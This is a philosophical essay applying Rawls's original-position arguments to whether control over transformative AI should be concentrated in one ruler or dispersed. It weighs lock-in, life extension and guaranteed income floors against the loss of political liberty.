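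This seems too strict for the question of control over AI. Rawls is writing about a society's particular political culture, which the veil hides. But the veil doesn't hide general facts about psychology and politics, including how people tend to behave when nobody can remove them. These facts don't yield a probability, but they make it hard to believe that the chance of a bad controller is one in a million. They also count against treating a bad controller as certain.

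A more basic difficulty is that the list of outcomes may be incomplete. Dominitz and Manski point out that classical decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible, which leaves no place for outcomes that nobody has thought of. They propose giving each state a number between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1. They also allow a catch-all "residual" state and suggest setting bounds on how good or bad it could be. Estimates about transformative AI seem to need such a category.

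Even complete ignorance of the odds would not force the parties to use maximin. Dominitz and Manski also discuss minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available in each state and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. On the raw incomes in the example, B can fall short by 70, when the controller turns out to be good, and A by at most 29.9, so minimax regret picks A. If every doubling of income counts the same, it picks B, because going from 30 to 0.1 is then a much bigger loss than going from 100 to 30. So not knowing the probabilities doesn't settle the choice without some view about how bad the bad outcomes are.

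### If the odds are partly known

This partly explains why Rawls came to give the probability condition a minor role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this suggests that the parties should still choose Rawls's principles even if they know something about their likely positions, just as homeowners insure against fire although they know that a fire is unlikely.

If the other two conditions hold completely, the probabilities don't matter. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* makes this point as a criticism of Rawls. Someone who finds anything below a certain income unacceptable and cares nothing for anything above it will take that income whenever they can get it, whatever the probabilities of the other outcomes. On this view, maximin and uncertainty are a distraction. That seems correct for the extreme case, but few real preferences are so extreme. People accept a small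 risk of dying in a car crash to spend a day at the seaside. If the chance of a bad controller were reliably estimated at one in a billion, the horror of the worst case would be a poor reason to refuse a hundredfold rise in everyone's income.

So the argument can survive a partial failure of the probability condition, but it survives a complete failure only if the alternative is unacceptable even when it goes well. Concentrated control may be such an alternative. It is uncertain what the controller will do with the power, but from the start everyone else loses any means of removing the controller. If that loss is itself intolerable, a party faces it with near certainty and doesn't need to predict the controller's character.

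For the remaining risks, poor evidence weakens the case for gambling. Rawls allows that the parties might take great risks for their descendants if objective information showed the probable gains to be so large that refusing them would seem irresponsible. A defender of concentrated control could cite the enormous wealth it promises, but would also need a well-supported estimate that the gains are probable. "Decently likely" or one person's estimate of 90 to 99 per cent would hardly be enough. This reply assumes that the parties have a safe alternative. If dispersed control could also end in catastrophe, refusing concentrated control would not avoid the gamble, and the parties would have to compare two sets of odds that nobody knows well.

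## Which outcomes the parties could not accept

The parties can reject concentrated control without predicting the ruler's character only if losing the power to remove the ruler is unacceptable in itself. If people could live with that loss, the case against concentrated control depends on the chance of something worse. So the parties need a way to tell unacceptable outcomes from disappointing ones.

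### Convictions and commitments

Rawls's argument for liberty of conscience comes close to a test of which outcomes the parties could not accept, though he gives no checklist. He considers this liberty settled and uses it as a model for defending the others, but admits that the reasoning is not always as convincing for them. The parties do not know what their religious or moral convictions are, or even whether they have any, but the possibility that they do is enough for the argument. Someone who recognises a religious or moral obligation regards it as absolutely binding, and cannot agree to fulfil less of it in return for greater means of pursuing other aims.

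A woman who believes she must pray with others every week can still live by that belief if her income halves, though her life will be harder. If the state bans her congregation, a pay rise cannot restore what she has lost. On this reading, an outcome is unacceptable if it takes away what a person needs to hold convictions and act on them. Rawls adds that free people have a highest-order interest in being able to revise their aims, including their fundamental ones. An outcome can therefore be unacceptable even for someone who currently agrees with everything the state demands.

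Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment leads to a similar test. People who agree in good faith must be able to keep the agreement even in the worst case, so Rawls concludes that nobody can agree to a principle if there is a real possibility of an outcome they could not accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties must be able to endorse the principles willingly once they live under them, so putting up with the outcome is not enough. This matters for AI because a ruler with transformative AI might be able to make everyone comply, and people who obey because they have no choice have not accepted the terms.

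Rawls qualifies both arguments. The parties may not put their convictions in jeopardy "unless there is no alternative", and if every available principle carried similar risks, they would have to set the strains of commitment aside. So the test can't rule out an arrangement until it has been compared with the alternatives, including dispersed control, which could also lead to catastrophe.

### A cruel ruler

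If the ruler who controls transformative AI persecutes people for pleasure, or because they are in the way, and nobody can remove that ruler, the outcome is unacceptable by any sensible test. It is harder to say whether the parties must reject an arrangement just because it might produce such a ruler.

Rawls faced a similar question about utilitarianism. A utilitarian can say that an accurate calculation of everyone's welfare would never justify persecuting a minority, at least in reasonably favourable conditions. Rawls answers that the parties might as well guarantee freedom outright, since they gain nothing by leaving it to the calculation. That answer does not carry over to AI, because concentrated control is assumed to bring much greater wealth, and parties who insisted on a guarantee against a cruel ruler would give up some of it.

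The objection to gambling on the ruler's character therefore has to come from the strains of commitment, and it depends on what counts as a real possibility. Rawls gives no threshold, though a chance of one in a billion probably doesn't count. But even the 2026 post described earlier, which is optimistic about secure rulers, leaves a 1 to 10 per cent chance of very bad outcomes, and a trustee could hardly call that remote.

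Dispersed control doesn't prevent cruelty. Elected governments have tortured people, and some police officers beat prisoners. But the victims, or others acting for them, can expose the abuse, take the officials to court or vote out whoever protected them. Under a ruler whom nobody can remove, a victim has no one to appeal to, and the abuse can last for the rest of the victim's life.

### A ruler with one creed

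A kind ruler under whom everyone prospers might still require everyone to live by the ruler's creed, which could be a religion or a secular doctrine about the right way to live. Rawls would object that even people who share the creed lose the right to change their minds. He argues that the parties cannot give any one authority the right to settle questions of theological doctrine. A believer may accept a church as infallible and obey it in everything, but they do so by exercising their own liberty, and they remain free to leave.

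A ruler with transformative AI might claim that a superhumanly intelligent system has shown the creed to be true. Rawls allows the state to limit liberty of conscience only to prevent a reasonably certain threat to public order, and it must justify the limit with evidence and reasoning acceptable to all. He contrasts Locke and Rousseau, who wanted to deny toleration to some groups because they thought them dangerous to civil peace, with Thomas Aquinas, who defended executing heretics because he believed heresy corrupts the soul. Experience could show that Locke and Rousseau were wrong about the danger, but no ordinary evidence could settle whether heresy corrupts the soul.

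If nobody can check the AI's reasoning, its proof of a religion is no better for public purposes than Aquinas's premise. A system with an excellent record on questions people can check does seem to deserve some trust on those they can't, and many people would have good reason to follow its advice. But that would not be a reason for the ruler to force the advice on the rest, who could still reasonably doubt it.

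Rawls mentions one situation in which a person might consent to unequal liberty. A government may tolerate someone's religion as long as they don't protest, and demanding equality would bring worse repression that they can't resist. People who already live under a ruler they cannot remove may well have to accept such a bargain. The parties have no reason to accept one, since nobody is threatening them and they do not know which doctrines are strong or weak.

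A milder creed is harder to judge. The optimistic post's author imagines a ruler who requires regular festivals in their own honour, and thinks a near-utopia would be well worth the enforced admiration. Most people could probably live with the festivals. But some religious believers consider paying homage to a human being idolatry, and would rather go to prison. A trustee does not know whether they represent one of these believers, so a demand that is trivial for nearly everyone can still fail the test.

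It seems the parties could accept an official religion that leaves dissenters alone. Rawls thinks it unjust for the state to favour a religion at all, but England has an established church and few of its atheists would describe their lives as intolerable. An arrangement can therefore violate Rawls's principles without meeting the unacceptable-outcome condition. Defenders of a generous ruler can argue that the same is true of that ruler's regime.

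### A generous ruler

In the final case, everyone is rich and free to worship, speak, travel and choose their work, and the ruler has no creed to impose. People lack only a say in what the most capable AI systems do and a way to replace the person who decides. Isolating this loss requires the large assumption that their income always arrives.

If incomes were the same under a ruler as under dispersed control, hardly any party would choose the ruler, because they would give up their say for nothing. This shows that having a say matters apart from wealth, but not that losing it is unacceptable, since a person can prefer one arrangement and still be able to live with the other. The parties' actual choice is between having a say and having several times more money.

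Rawls opposes this trade. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), he applies the priority of liberty even when the people who gain from greater efficiency are the same people who lose the liberty, which is almost exactly the position of the generous ruler's subjects. He makes an exception for societies that cannot yet establish the basic liberties, but this would not help the ruler, because Rawls says the necessary level of economic development need not be especially high. A society about to build transformative AI would surely have reached it.

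Using this rule to prove that the outcome is unacceptable would be circular, though, because people who doubt that liberty should take priority over wealth will not accept the priority as a premise. They can also draw on the 1981 lecture, where Rawls compares his view with that of Alexander Meiklejohn, an American defender of free speech who often seemed to let self-government override everything else. Rawls gives priority to the basic liberties as a family and counts self-government as only one important value among others. A defender of the generous ruler can reply that most of those liberties would survive under that ruler.

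The ruler could also try to meet Rawls's rule by claiming that people must give up their political liberties to protect their other liberties, perhaps from someone who would use powerful AI to attack them. That is at least the right kind of justification. But Rawls distinguishes restricting a liberty from regulating it, as rules of order regulate a debate so that everyone can speak, and he wants to preserve what he calls each liberty's "central range of application". Limiting who may operate a dangerous system might count as regulation, but denying everybody any means of replacing the ruler would take away the central part of political liberty.

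### Power without authority

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that power over others is open to objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even if the person who holds it has noble ends. In his sense, one person has power over another if they can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs and desires, and the other can't do the same in return. The paper is mostly about search engines, social media and automated decisions by governments.

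The strength of the freedom objection to the generous ruler depends on what freedom is. If it is the absence of interference, a ruler who leaves people alone does not reduce it. Theorists in the republican tradition of political philosophy want to reduce even the possibility of arbitrary interference. On their view, the ruler's subjects are unfree however well the ruler behaves, because the ruler could interfere at any time.

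The equality objection doesn't depend on that dispute. Lazar thinks a one-way relationship of power leaves people socially unequal even if the powerful person treats the others well. The self-determination objection is that the shared terms of people's lives should in some sense express their collective will, but under the generous ruler they express one person's will.

Lazar discusses the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, which worked properly on smartphones only through a system developed by Google and Apple. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not add to the work of human contact tracers. Lazar sets aside whether this was the right balance. He argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made the choice, since private companies had no authority to decide for everyone. He thinks that the more an institution pervades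 people's lives, the more important it is that its authority comes from those people.

This argument makes a good case that the generous ruler would act without authority, but it doesn't establish that nobody could accept the result. Lazar calls his objections presumptive and concedes that the good that power does might override them. Plenty of people used contact-tracing apps without finding their lives unbearable, though the ruler's power would be far greater. Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how concentrated it is, and the generous ruler would come close to the maximum on every measure. The objections would therefore be about as strong as they can get, but they would have to be weighed against the large benefit of a hundredfold increase in everyone's income.

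### Self-respect without a vote

Rawls has a more direct reason to think the parties would refuse. The social bases of self-respect are among the primary goods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling self-respect "perhaps the most important" of them. Rawls thinks self-respect normally depends on the respect of others. Equal political liberties support it because they leave no "passive citizens" who rely on others to protect their rights. Under the generous ruler, everyone but the ruler is a passive citizen, and everyone knows it. Rawls also thinks mutual respect includes a willingness to explain oneself when overruling others. The ruler might explain every decision, but nobody could require the ruler to do so.

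It isn't obvious how much this would hurt. Rawls worries most about people who have less than their fellow citizens and must accept worse prospects for the others' benefit. Under the generous ruler, no citizen has a vote, and losing it along with everybody else may be less humiliating than belonging to the only group without one. Rawls also believes that people tend to support whatever affirms their own good, and this arrangement makes them all rich, so most of them might sincerely accept it. His theory of international justice lets some non-democratic societies into the agreement, which suggests that he did not think life without democracy was always intolerable.

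The better argument against the generous ruler is that the parties can only choose an arrangement in which the ruler cannot be removed and might turn out to be generous. People's freedom to worship and speak would last only as long as that ruler, or the next one, wanted it to. If permanent generosity were firmly guaranteed, reasonable people could probably disagree about whether the outcome was unacceptable.

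### Would secure power improve the ruler?

The optimistic 2026 post offers something close to such a guarantee. It argues that people have misread history, and that rulers became worse by competing for power, not by having it. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family, so kings behaved like people under threat. By this argument, a ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI and no rivals would be safer than anyone has ever been. The post also claims that most people wish others more good than harm, that circumstances shape character more than folk psychology suggests, and that safety brings out the best in people. If so, a mostly decent ruler should become more decent over the decades.

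The ruler would also have little to gain from exploitation. Leopold II's regime brutalised people in the Congo for rubber, and Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money, but a ruler whose AI systems could produce almost anything could make everybody rich while giving up very little. An honest and competent AI adviser would also prevent disastrous mistakes and tell the ruler when critics had a point. In Khrushchev's Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. A competent adviser would have recognised that the promise was unrealistic.

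Fear and greed probably explain much of the cruelty of past rulers, but if no ruler has ever had secure power, history cannot confirm that security improves rulers either. The author concedes that the psychological evidence is indirect, and bases the account of Russian serfdom entirely on questions put to two AI models. Security also removes a reason for treating people well. The author notes that rulers' treatment of their subjects has historically depended on how much they needed the subjects' loyalty. A ruler who needs nobody's labour and fears no rebellion can follow their own preferences, whatever those are.

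The author accepts that competition for power favours bad individuals, so even if most people would make good rulers, the chance of a terrible one could be much higher than the share of such people in the population. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a hundred would make a terrible ruler, and that such people are 20 times as likely as anyone else to win control. The chance of a terrible ruler is then about 17 per cent, not 1 per cent. Security wouldn't help with such rulers, since the author expects it to make a ruler's values more coherent, which is bad if those values are cruel on balance.

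The adviser's honesty is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an obedient adviser stops criticising when the ruler tells it to. The author thinks most rulers would see asking for flattery as a weakness, but concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions. A devout ruler might see doubt as a temptation and, with a clear conscience, forbid the adviser to encourage it. A ruler who does listen faces another problem. Lazar suggests that an AI system exercises power itself when it can substantially affect people and nobody effectively controls it. A ruler who learned everything from one such system might not really be in charge.

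Even if the argument succeeded, it would show that a generous ruler is more likely than a cruel or dogmatic one, but it would not make living without a say any more acceptable. One reason the author gives for trusting the powerful is that they usually take good care of their children and pets, but even a well-kept dog has no control over its comfortable life. The author does not claim that this is ideal, and thinks it would be much better if a small group in control of such AI took its direction from a democratic process.

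### Lock-in

Lock-in means that an arrangement becomes permanent, or so hard to reverse that the people living under it have no realistic way to change it. Past tyrants needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate, and the tyrants eventually died. A ruler whose AI systems did the fighting and the work would not need anyone's cooperation and might find a way to avoid ageing, so everyone else would be stuck under that rule.

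The possibility of lock-in strengthens Rawls's appeal to finality. He stipulates that the parties in the original position may not renegotiate. A critic can object that real societies amend constitutions and overthrow governments, so real people need not be as cautious as the parties. With lock-in, real people could not go back either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly defends maximin on the grounds that the choice of society's basic structure sets the conditions for all later choices, so people who choose badly cannot recover their losses. Even someone who loves taking risks should be careful with this choice, because a repressive society might leave her few chances to take the risks she enjoys.

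Lock-in also makes small risks add up. Suppose that each new ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being bad, and that a bad ruler ensures that every successor is bad. After 14 rulers, the chance of permanent bad rule is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51 per cent. If each reign covers the same number of people, about 30 per cent of everyone who lives under these 14 rulers lives under a bad one. The parties do not know their generation, so each has a 30 per cent chance of representing someone who lives under a bad ruler, about six times the risk under the first ruler alone. An immortal ruler would avoid these successions, but then everything would depend on one person.

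Permanence makes good outcomes bigger too, since a hundredfold income for ever is worth more than one that lasts a decade. Lock-in favours caution mainly because people who share control now can still hand it to a ruler later, when they may know more about whether power improves people, whereas they could not reverse a handover made now. This advantage lasts only as long as control stays dispersed, and the optimistic post's author doubts that dispersed control would be stable.

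Rawls imagines a son judging his father's choice of principles. If the father secured equal liberty, the son could not complain that his father had neglected his interests, unless the alternative was so attractive that the father had clearly failed to think of him. An advocate of concentrated control would say that a hundred times the income is that attractive. But under equal liberty, a son who wanted the wealth could still join with others to choose a ruler, while under concentrated control he would have no way to get his say back.

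## Whether more wealth matters little above a guaranteed minimum

A hundredfold income appeals only to people who would still want much more money once they were rich. In the earlier comparison, people under dispersed control already have 30 times today's typical income, or about $105,000 a year. The guaranteed-minimum condition holds if they would hardly care about getting more. In the 1999 text, Rawls describes a chooser who "cares very little, if anything" for gains above what maximin secures.

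The political theorist Brian Barry and the philosopher Allen Buchanan objected that a rational chooser has no reason to care little about wealth above a guaranteed minimum. If they are right, the parties could reasonably take some risk to get a larger income.

### Why would anyone stop wanting more?

Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties do not know their own aims or how much money those aims would require. A party might represent a man who wants a quiet life with his family, or a woman who wants to restore a fleet of old sailing ships. The man may have all he needs at $105,000 a year, but the woman will not. This makes it hard to explain why the parties would be nearly indifferent to more money.

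It is also odd that the indifference should start exactly at the level maximin secures, since that level depends on which options are available. If somebody devised a form of dispersed control that gave everyone 40 times today's income, the guaranteed level would rise from 30 to 40, and the parties would be expected to care about the difference. But before anyone devised it, the parties were supposed, under the condition, to care very little about anything above 30.

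One possible explanation for the indifference is that each person has a life plan that needs a certain amount of money, and has no use for more. Econlib replies that Rawls's own account rules this out, because he describes a life plan as made up of smaller plans that a person can fulfil separately or one after another. Someone who can afford cello lessons but not a boat has fulfilled part of a plan, and more money would let them fulfil more of it.

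Chiong, in *The Social Safety Net*, accepts that people need some minimum to lead satisfactory lives, but denies that this supports maximin. Suppose that in three possible circumstances one option yields 5, 6 and 8, and another yields 4, 7 and 9. Maximin picks the first. But if a person needs at least 6.5 for a satisfactory life, the second option provides it in the last two circumstances and the first only in the last. The second therefore gives a better chance of a satisfactory life, whatever the odds, as long as the middle circumstance is possible.

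Chiong thinks that in poor societies, even the best guaranteed minimum may be too low to live on decently. The parties do not know how rich their society is, so they cannot rule this out. He proposes that after securing equal liberty, a society should bring as many people as possible up to a satisfactory standard of living, and everyone if it can afford to. This is a serious objection to Rawls because it does not depend on people being greedy. People who care only about reaching a decent minimum may still have a reason to gamble if the cautious option leaves them short of it.

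### A reply from Rawls's hierarchy of interests

Alexander Kaufman replied to Barry and Buchanan on Rawls's behalf in 2013. Rawls's own text also supports a reply, which has four premises.

The first premise is that the guaranteed minimum includes equal liberties and opportunities as well as an income. The second is that the parties rank their interests. Rawls argues that they must secure their fundamental aims and their freedom to revise those aims before the means to satisfy other desires. The third is that this ranking takes full effect once a society has met people's material needs well enough for them to use their liberties. Rawls thinks people's interest in liberty becomes more intense from then on, and he cites John Stuart Mill for a similar idea. The fourth is that the parties can pursue larger gains only by risking their liberties.

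If all four are true, the parties can still value money, as long as they care little about it compared with what they might lose. Someone who would gladly pick up a banknote from the pavement might refuse to run across a motorway for it. Rawls's wording partly supports this reading, since he says a further advantage is not worth the chance "especially when" the chooser may lose much that is important. The reading also explains why the parties care little about gains above the guaranteed level, since that level is the most they can have without risking their liberties.

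The premises are not equally secure. Chiong points out that the first fails in a society too poor to provide the minimum. The fourth holds for concentrated control by definition, because people who cannot remove their ruler have already lost much of their political liberty. The third depends on what extra wealth can buy, and transformative AI could change that greatly.

The second premise is the most disputed. Some people think all interests are commensurable, meaning that some gain in one would always make up for a given loss in another. In his later work, Rawls says that he and people who hold this view seem to reach an impasse. But he adds that we can test the priority of liberty by looking for counterexamples and asking whether, on reflection, what it implies still seems right. This is a fair test, and transformative AI is an obvious place to look for a counterexample.

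Even if the reply succeeds, it covers only choices that put liberties at stake. Suppose two countries both keep AI under democratic control, but one taxes AI profits at 30 per cent and the other at 60. Neither tax rate threatens anyone's liberty, so the parties would have no special reason to treat the difference in income as unimportant. Barry and Buchanan's objection seems right in that case.

### Five per cent of a much larger economy

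Transformative AI might make the guaranteed-minimum condition easier to satisfy, because a much richer society can afford a much better minimum. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "cornucopia" scenario in which 5 per cent of economic output would give every human being $40,000 a year, along with futuristic health care and entertainment.

The payments alone would cost roughly $300 trillion a year for the 2018 population of about 7.6 billion. World output would therefore have to reach about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on whether one adjusts for price differences between countries. World output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace the required growth, about six doublings, would take about 210 years. But Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that an economy run by machines with human-level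 intelligence could double every year or even every month.

The minimum would still be affordable if dispersed control made the economy much smaller. Suppose output reached only 30 per cent of the cornucopia level, the same ratio as the incomes of 30 and 100 in the earlier comparison. The payments would then take about 17 per cent of output instead of 5 per cent, leaving 83 per cent of a very large economy for everything else. A society with transformative AI would therefore be unlikely to face Chiong's problem of a minimum too low to live on, provided it chose to pay for one.

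Bostrom and colleagues also explain why great wealth can satisfy many values at once. Some values, called resource-satiable, need only limited resources, and people often neglect them only because they compete with something those people want more. In their example, a planner cares mostly about consumers who want meat, but also a little about animals. In a poor country, the planner may allow factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. In a rich enough country, even this slight concern for animals is reason to ban it, since consumers can easily afford the higher price.

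None of this shows that people would stop caring about money at $40,000, or at $105,000. Plenty of people already earn that much and still want a pay rise. A larger economy also raises both the minimum that people can be sure of and what they might gain by risking it. Whether the extra wealth matters depends on what people could buy with it.

### Cures that come too late

Better health may be the most valuable thing a richer society could offer. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that superintelligent AI could fairly quickly lead to technology that stops ageing and most accidents from limiting how long people live. For people who care a great deal about their own survival, or their family's, the best path to such AI may depend on whether it arrives soon enough to save them. Even without life extension, people's lives may go better overall if they live long enough to enjoy the better conditions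 for a while.

A 70-year-old woman with a failing heart has a good income and all her liberties, but the treatment she needs will not exist for another ten years. Suppose that under concentrated control it would exist next year. She is in much the same position as Chiong's person who needs 6.5 and is sure of only 5. The treatment matters far more to her than a larger house would, and it would be absurd to say that she cares very little about it.

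Rawls's list of primary goods makes this loss hard to see, because it includes neither health nor length of life. He describes the people whom the parties represent as cooperating with others over a complete life, and assumes that a complete life has roughly its usual length. If some arrangements would let people live for centuries and others would not, parties who ignored the difference would neglect something nearly everyone wants.

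If the parties count length of life, the worst position under well-run dispersed control might be that of someone who dies just before a cure arrives. About 60 million people die each year, so about 300 million would die during a five-year delay, though the new treatments would not have saved all of them. Under maximin, only the badness of the position matters, not how many people are in it. Dying of heart disease at 70 is a grave loss, but no worse than what has happened to people in every society so far. Life under a cruel and irremovable ruler could be much worse, and life extension would make it worse still by letting the ruler keep victims alive indefinitely.

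Parties who also consider numbers would notice that a delay harms only the people who die during it, whereas permanent concentrated control affects everyone who lives afterwards. If 100 billion people eventually lived under the resulting system, the 300 million who die during the delay would equal about 3 for every 1,000 of them. Since the veil hides their generation, each party would be far more likely to represent someone who lives under that system than someone whom the delay kills.

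The length of the delay depends on how sharing control slows the economy. If sharing makes the economy smaller at first but it then grows just as fast as it would have otherwise, the people with 30 times today's income will eventually have 100 times. That increase takes about 21 months if the economy doubles every year, and about 60 years at the past century's growth rate. But if sharing permanently slows growth, the gap keeps widening. After ten years, an economy that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large, while one that doubles every two years is 32 times as large.

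It is hard to say which of these is closer to the truth, and an advocate of concentrated control would have to show that the delay is long. Even people who want to live as long as possible might accept some delay, because superintelligent AI could itself be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care little about the distant future of their own lives might prefer to postpone its arrival until they are close to death.

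### Aims that no amount of wealth would satisfy

The want for a cure is limited, because a person who has been cured does not need a second cure for the same disease. People's wants for food, housing and everyday comfort also seem to have limits, though these differ from person to person. If dispersed control of AI supplies cures and these other goods, people lose little by giving up a larger income.

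For some people's aims, more wealth still matters far above a guaranteed minimum. Stein-Perlman (2021), in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, imagines a bargain in which human civilisation lasts ten billion years on Earth and almost everyone has a better life than anyone has had so far, but people may never use resources from outside the solar system. He thought that current elites would overwhelmingly accept this, but that wiser versions of them would probably regard it as the greatest catastrophe ever. He reasoned that if many wonderful planets are far better than one, settling for one wastes almost everything. The post now carries a note that he no longer endorses it.

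Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could reach between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> stars, enough to support about 10<sup>35</sup> human lives over the remaining lifetime of the universe. Someone who thinks each additional good life adds as much value as the last would never reach a point where more resources hardly matter.

Rawls's parties would not reason this way on their own behalf. Rawls argues that they would reject the classical form of utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who exists, because it could require the population to keep growing even as the average person became worse off. The parties want to advance the interests of the people they represent, not to increase total welfare. Filling a galaxy with happy strangers would not benefit the person a party represents unless that person cared about it.

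A party might represent someone who does care about it, such as Stein-Perlman in 2021. Behind the veil of ignorance, the party cannot assume that its client has modest aims, or that the client has this particular aim. Concentrated control would serve the aim only if the ruler shared it, and a ruler who wanted to keep the stars as a private nature reserve would frustrate it completely. Under dispersed control, people with unlimited aims could at least use their own share of resources and try to persuade others. So the possibility of having unlimited aims is a reason to want more resources, but not a clear reason to let someone else control them.

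Greater wealth for everyone also cannot satisfy the desire for status. Rawls points out that if people's standing depended on having more than others, one person could gain only at another's expense. A hundredfold rise in everyone's income would leave the total amount of status unchanged. He therefore wants people's standing to rest on equal citizenship, and expects that people who have it will take little interest in how their income compares with others'. This may be optimistic about human nature, but it means that the desire for status gives the parties no reason to prefer the arrangement that makes everyone richer.

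A longer life is the hardest case for Rawls's condition that people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. Unlike distant planets, it is something nearly everyone wants, and unlike status, everyone can have more of it at once. The parties can't assume that they represent one of the people who might tire of living after a few centuries. If concentrated control were the only way to get much longer lives, Rawls's condition would be very hard to defend.

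### Can a large enough gain outweigh liberty?

Under Rawls's priority rule, no economic gain, however large, can justify limiting a basic liberty. Rawls says that establishing this priority would be "practically decisive" for the guaranteed-minimum condition, because parties who accepted it would not want to seek greater gains at the expense of their equal liberties.

That does not help with someone who doubts the priority in the first place. They will ask whether the rule still gives sensible answers when the gains become very large, and may point to Rawls's own example of a tiny guaranteed gain, where maximin eventually becomes irrational. But in that example the guaranteed amount, 1/*n*, shrinks towards nothing as the prize, *n*, grows, so the guaranteed minimum is not satisfactory and Rawls's own condition fails.

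A better test keeps the guarantee at 30 times today's income and raises the possible gain from 100 times to 1,000 times to a million times. If the extra money buys only more comfort, it seems reasonable to refuse the gamble at every step. People with $105,000 a year can already live well, and it is hard to think of a comfort worth giving up every means of removing a bad ruler. Someone who disagrees presumably wants the money for something other than comfort.

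Now suppose people could live 800 healthy years instead of 80 by giving up the right to vote. Many would accept, and that does not seem foolish. This looks like the counterexample that Rawls invited his critics to find. He could reply, as with the generous ruler, that the parties are offered only a chance of 800 good years, and that a longer life is worth having only if it goes reasonably well. That is a good reason to refuse, but it depends on how likely the ruler is to be cruel, and the priority rule was supposed to settle the matter regardless of that likelihood.

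Rawls concedes that as established beliefs change, the principles it seems rational to accept may change too. If scientists came to agree that only concentrated control could end ageing, the parties would have to take this into account. At present, that claim is far from established.

An advocate of concentrated control could also argue that longer life belongs with liberty rather than income. People have to be alive to revise their aims, so an arrangement that keeps them alive protects the interest that Rawls ranks highest. This is probably the best argument that the size of the forgone gain can matter under Rawls's own theory. But it works only if people cannot get longer lives in any other way. If dispersed control would produce the same treatments ten years later, people would be giving up their say permanently to save those who would die in those ten years. That is a terrible number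 of deaths, perhaps 600 million, and a party who might represent one of those people could not dismiss it. The party would also have to consider everyone born afterwards, who would have had both the treatments and the vote under dispersed control.

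## Concentrated control with a guaranteed income

An advocate of concentrated control can try to keep most of the wealth and remove the worst of the risk by adding a guaranteed income. A small group controls transformative AI and makes the economy as large as it can, while everyone else receives an income that never falls below a floor. In the earlier comparison, this is arrangement C, which gives people 95 times today's typical income under a good controller and a promised 10 times, or $35,000 a year, under a bad one. Dispersed control, arrangement B, gives a steady 30 times today's typical income.

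### Restricted utility

Rawls could defend his two principles fairly easily against average utility, because it guarantees nobody's liberty. Restricted utility, the alternative in his second comparison, is harder to argue against. It keeps everything in his two principles except the difference principle, and instead maximizes average utility while guaranteeing a social minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a society might set the minimum at a third of the median income, or at whatever amount keeps the poor from disrupting society.

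Rawls concedes that his strong arguments from liberty don't work against restricted utility. The maximin argument doesn't work either, because the worst-off person can still vote, worship and meet their basic needs, so the unacceptable-outcome condition fails. Rawls gives the probability condition no weight here, and the guaranteed-minimum condition is harder to meet when the possible gains are very large, such as much longer lives. Without a grave risk to guard against, the parties have no special reason to look only at the worst case.

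The same thing happens to the case against C if its floor is certain. C's worst outcome is then 10 and B's is 30, so maximin still ranks B first. But a person can live decently on $35,000 a year, so that outcome is tolerable as far as income goes, and the parties may as well weigh the odds. How far the odds favour C depends on the floor and on how a party values income, as these calculations from the invented incomes show.

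| How a party values income | C beats B if the chance of a bad controller is below (floor always paid) | C beats B if the chance of a bad controller is below (floor never paid) |
|---|---|---|
| Every extra dollar counts the same | 76% | 68% |
| Every doubling counts the same | 51% | 17% |
| Every doubling counts half as much as the one before | 25% | 0.2% |

The floor matters enormously to a cautious party but little to one who values every dollar equally. Suppose a party in the last row puts the chance of a bad controller at 10 per cent. They should choose C if they are sure of the floor, but B if there is more than about a 1.4 per cent chance that a bad controller would break the promise.

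Under C, unlike under restricted utility, people outside the group cannot vote the controllers out. Rawls would reject C for that reason alone, as he would reject the generous ruler. Someone who doubts that a vote is worth so much will see C as essentially the same as restricted utility. To answer that person, Rawls needs his arguments from reciprocity, publicity and stability.

### Does reciprocity help?

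Rawls uses a graph to explain reciprocity. This example illustrates the same point with invented numbers for a society with two equally large groups and four possible tax policies. Incomes are in thousands of dollars, and taxes on high earners fall with each row.

| Policy | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference principle | 20 | 30 | 25 |
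| Restricted utility | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Best for the rich | 11 | 47 | 29 |

Equal division leaves everyone poor because nobody gains by training or working harder. As taxes fall, both groups do better until the less advantaged have 20. Beyond that point, the more advantaged can gain only if the others lose. Rawls thinks that people who accept an idea of reciprocity would stop there. Under restricted utility, taxes would fall further, until the less advantaged have 15 and the more advantaged have 45, as long as the social minimum is no higher than 15.

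Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that this argument depends on the order in which one compares the policies. Moving directly from equal division to restricted utility benefits both groups, one by 5 and the other by 35. In a further move to the difference principle, the more advantaged would lose 15, so that move fails the test of benefiting everyone. Rawls has a reason to begin with equal division, but Otsuka finds no reason to consider higher taxes before lower ones. He thinks the difference principle can be rescued by a different account of reciprocity, based on whether particular people are worse off than they could have been. His criticism of Rawls's graph seems right. Replying that the people with least have the strongest claim comes close to assuming the difference principle.

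Reciprocity gives even less reason to reject C when the controller is good. People outside the group then get 95 instead of 30, so on income alone the difference principle would favor C. Rawls could answer that his measure of advantage also counts powers and positions of office, and outsiders would have none that mattered. If a bad controller pays only the floor, the complaint about income applies again, since the group is keeping wealth that outsiders would have shared under B.

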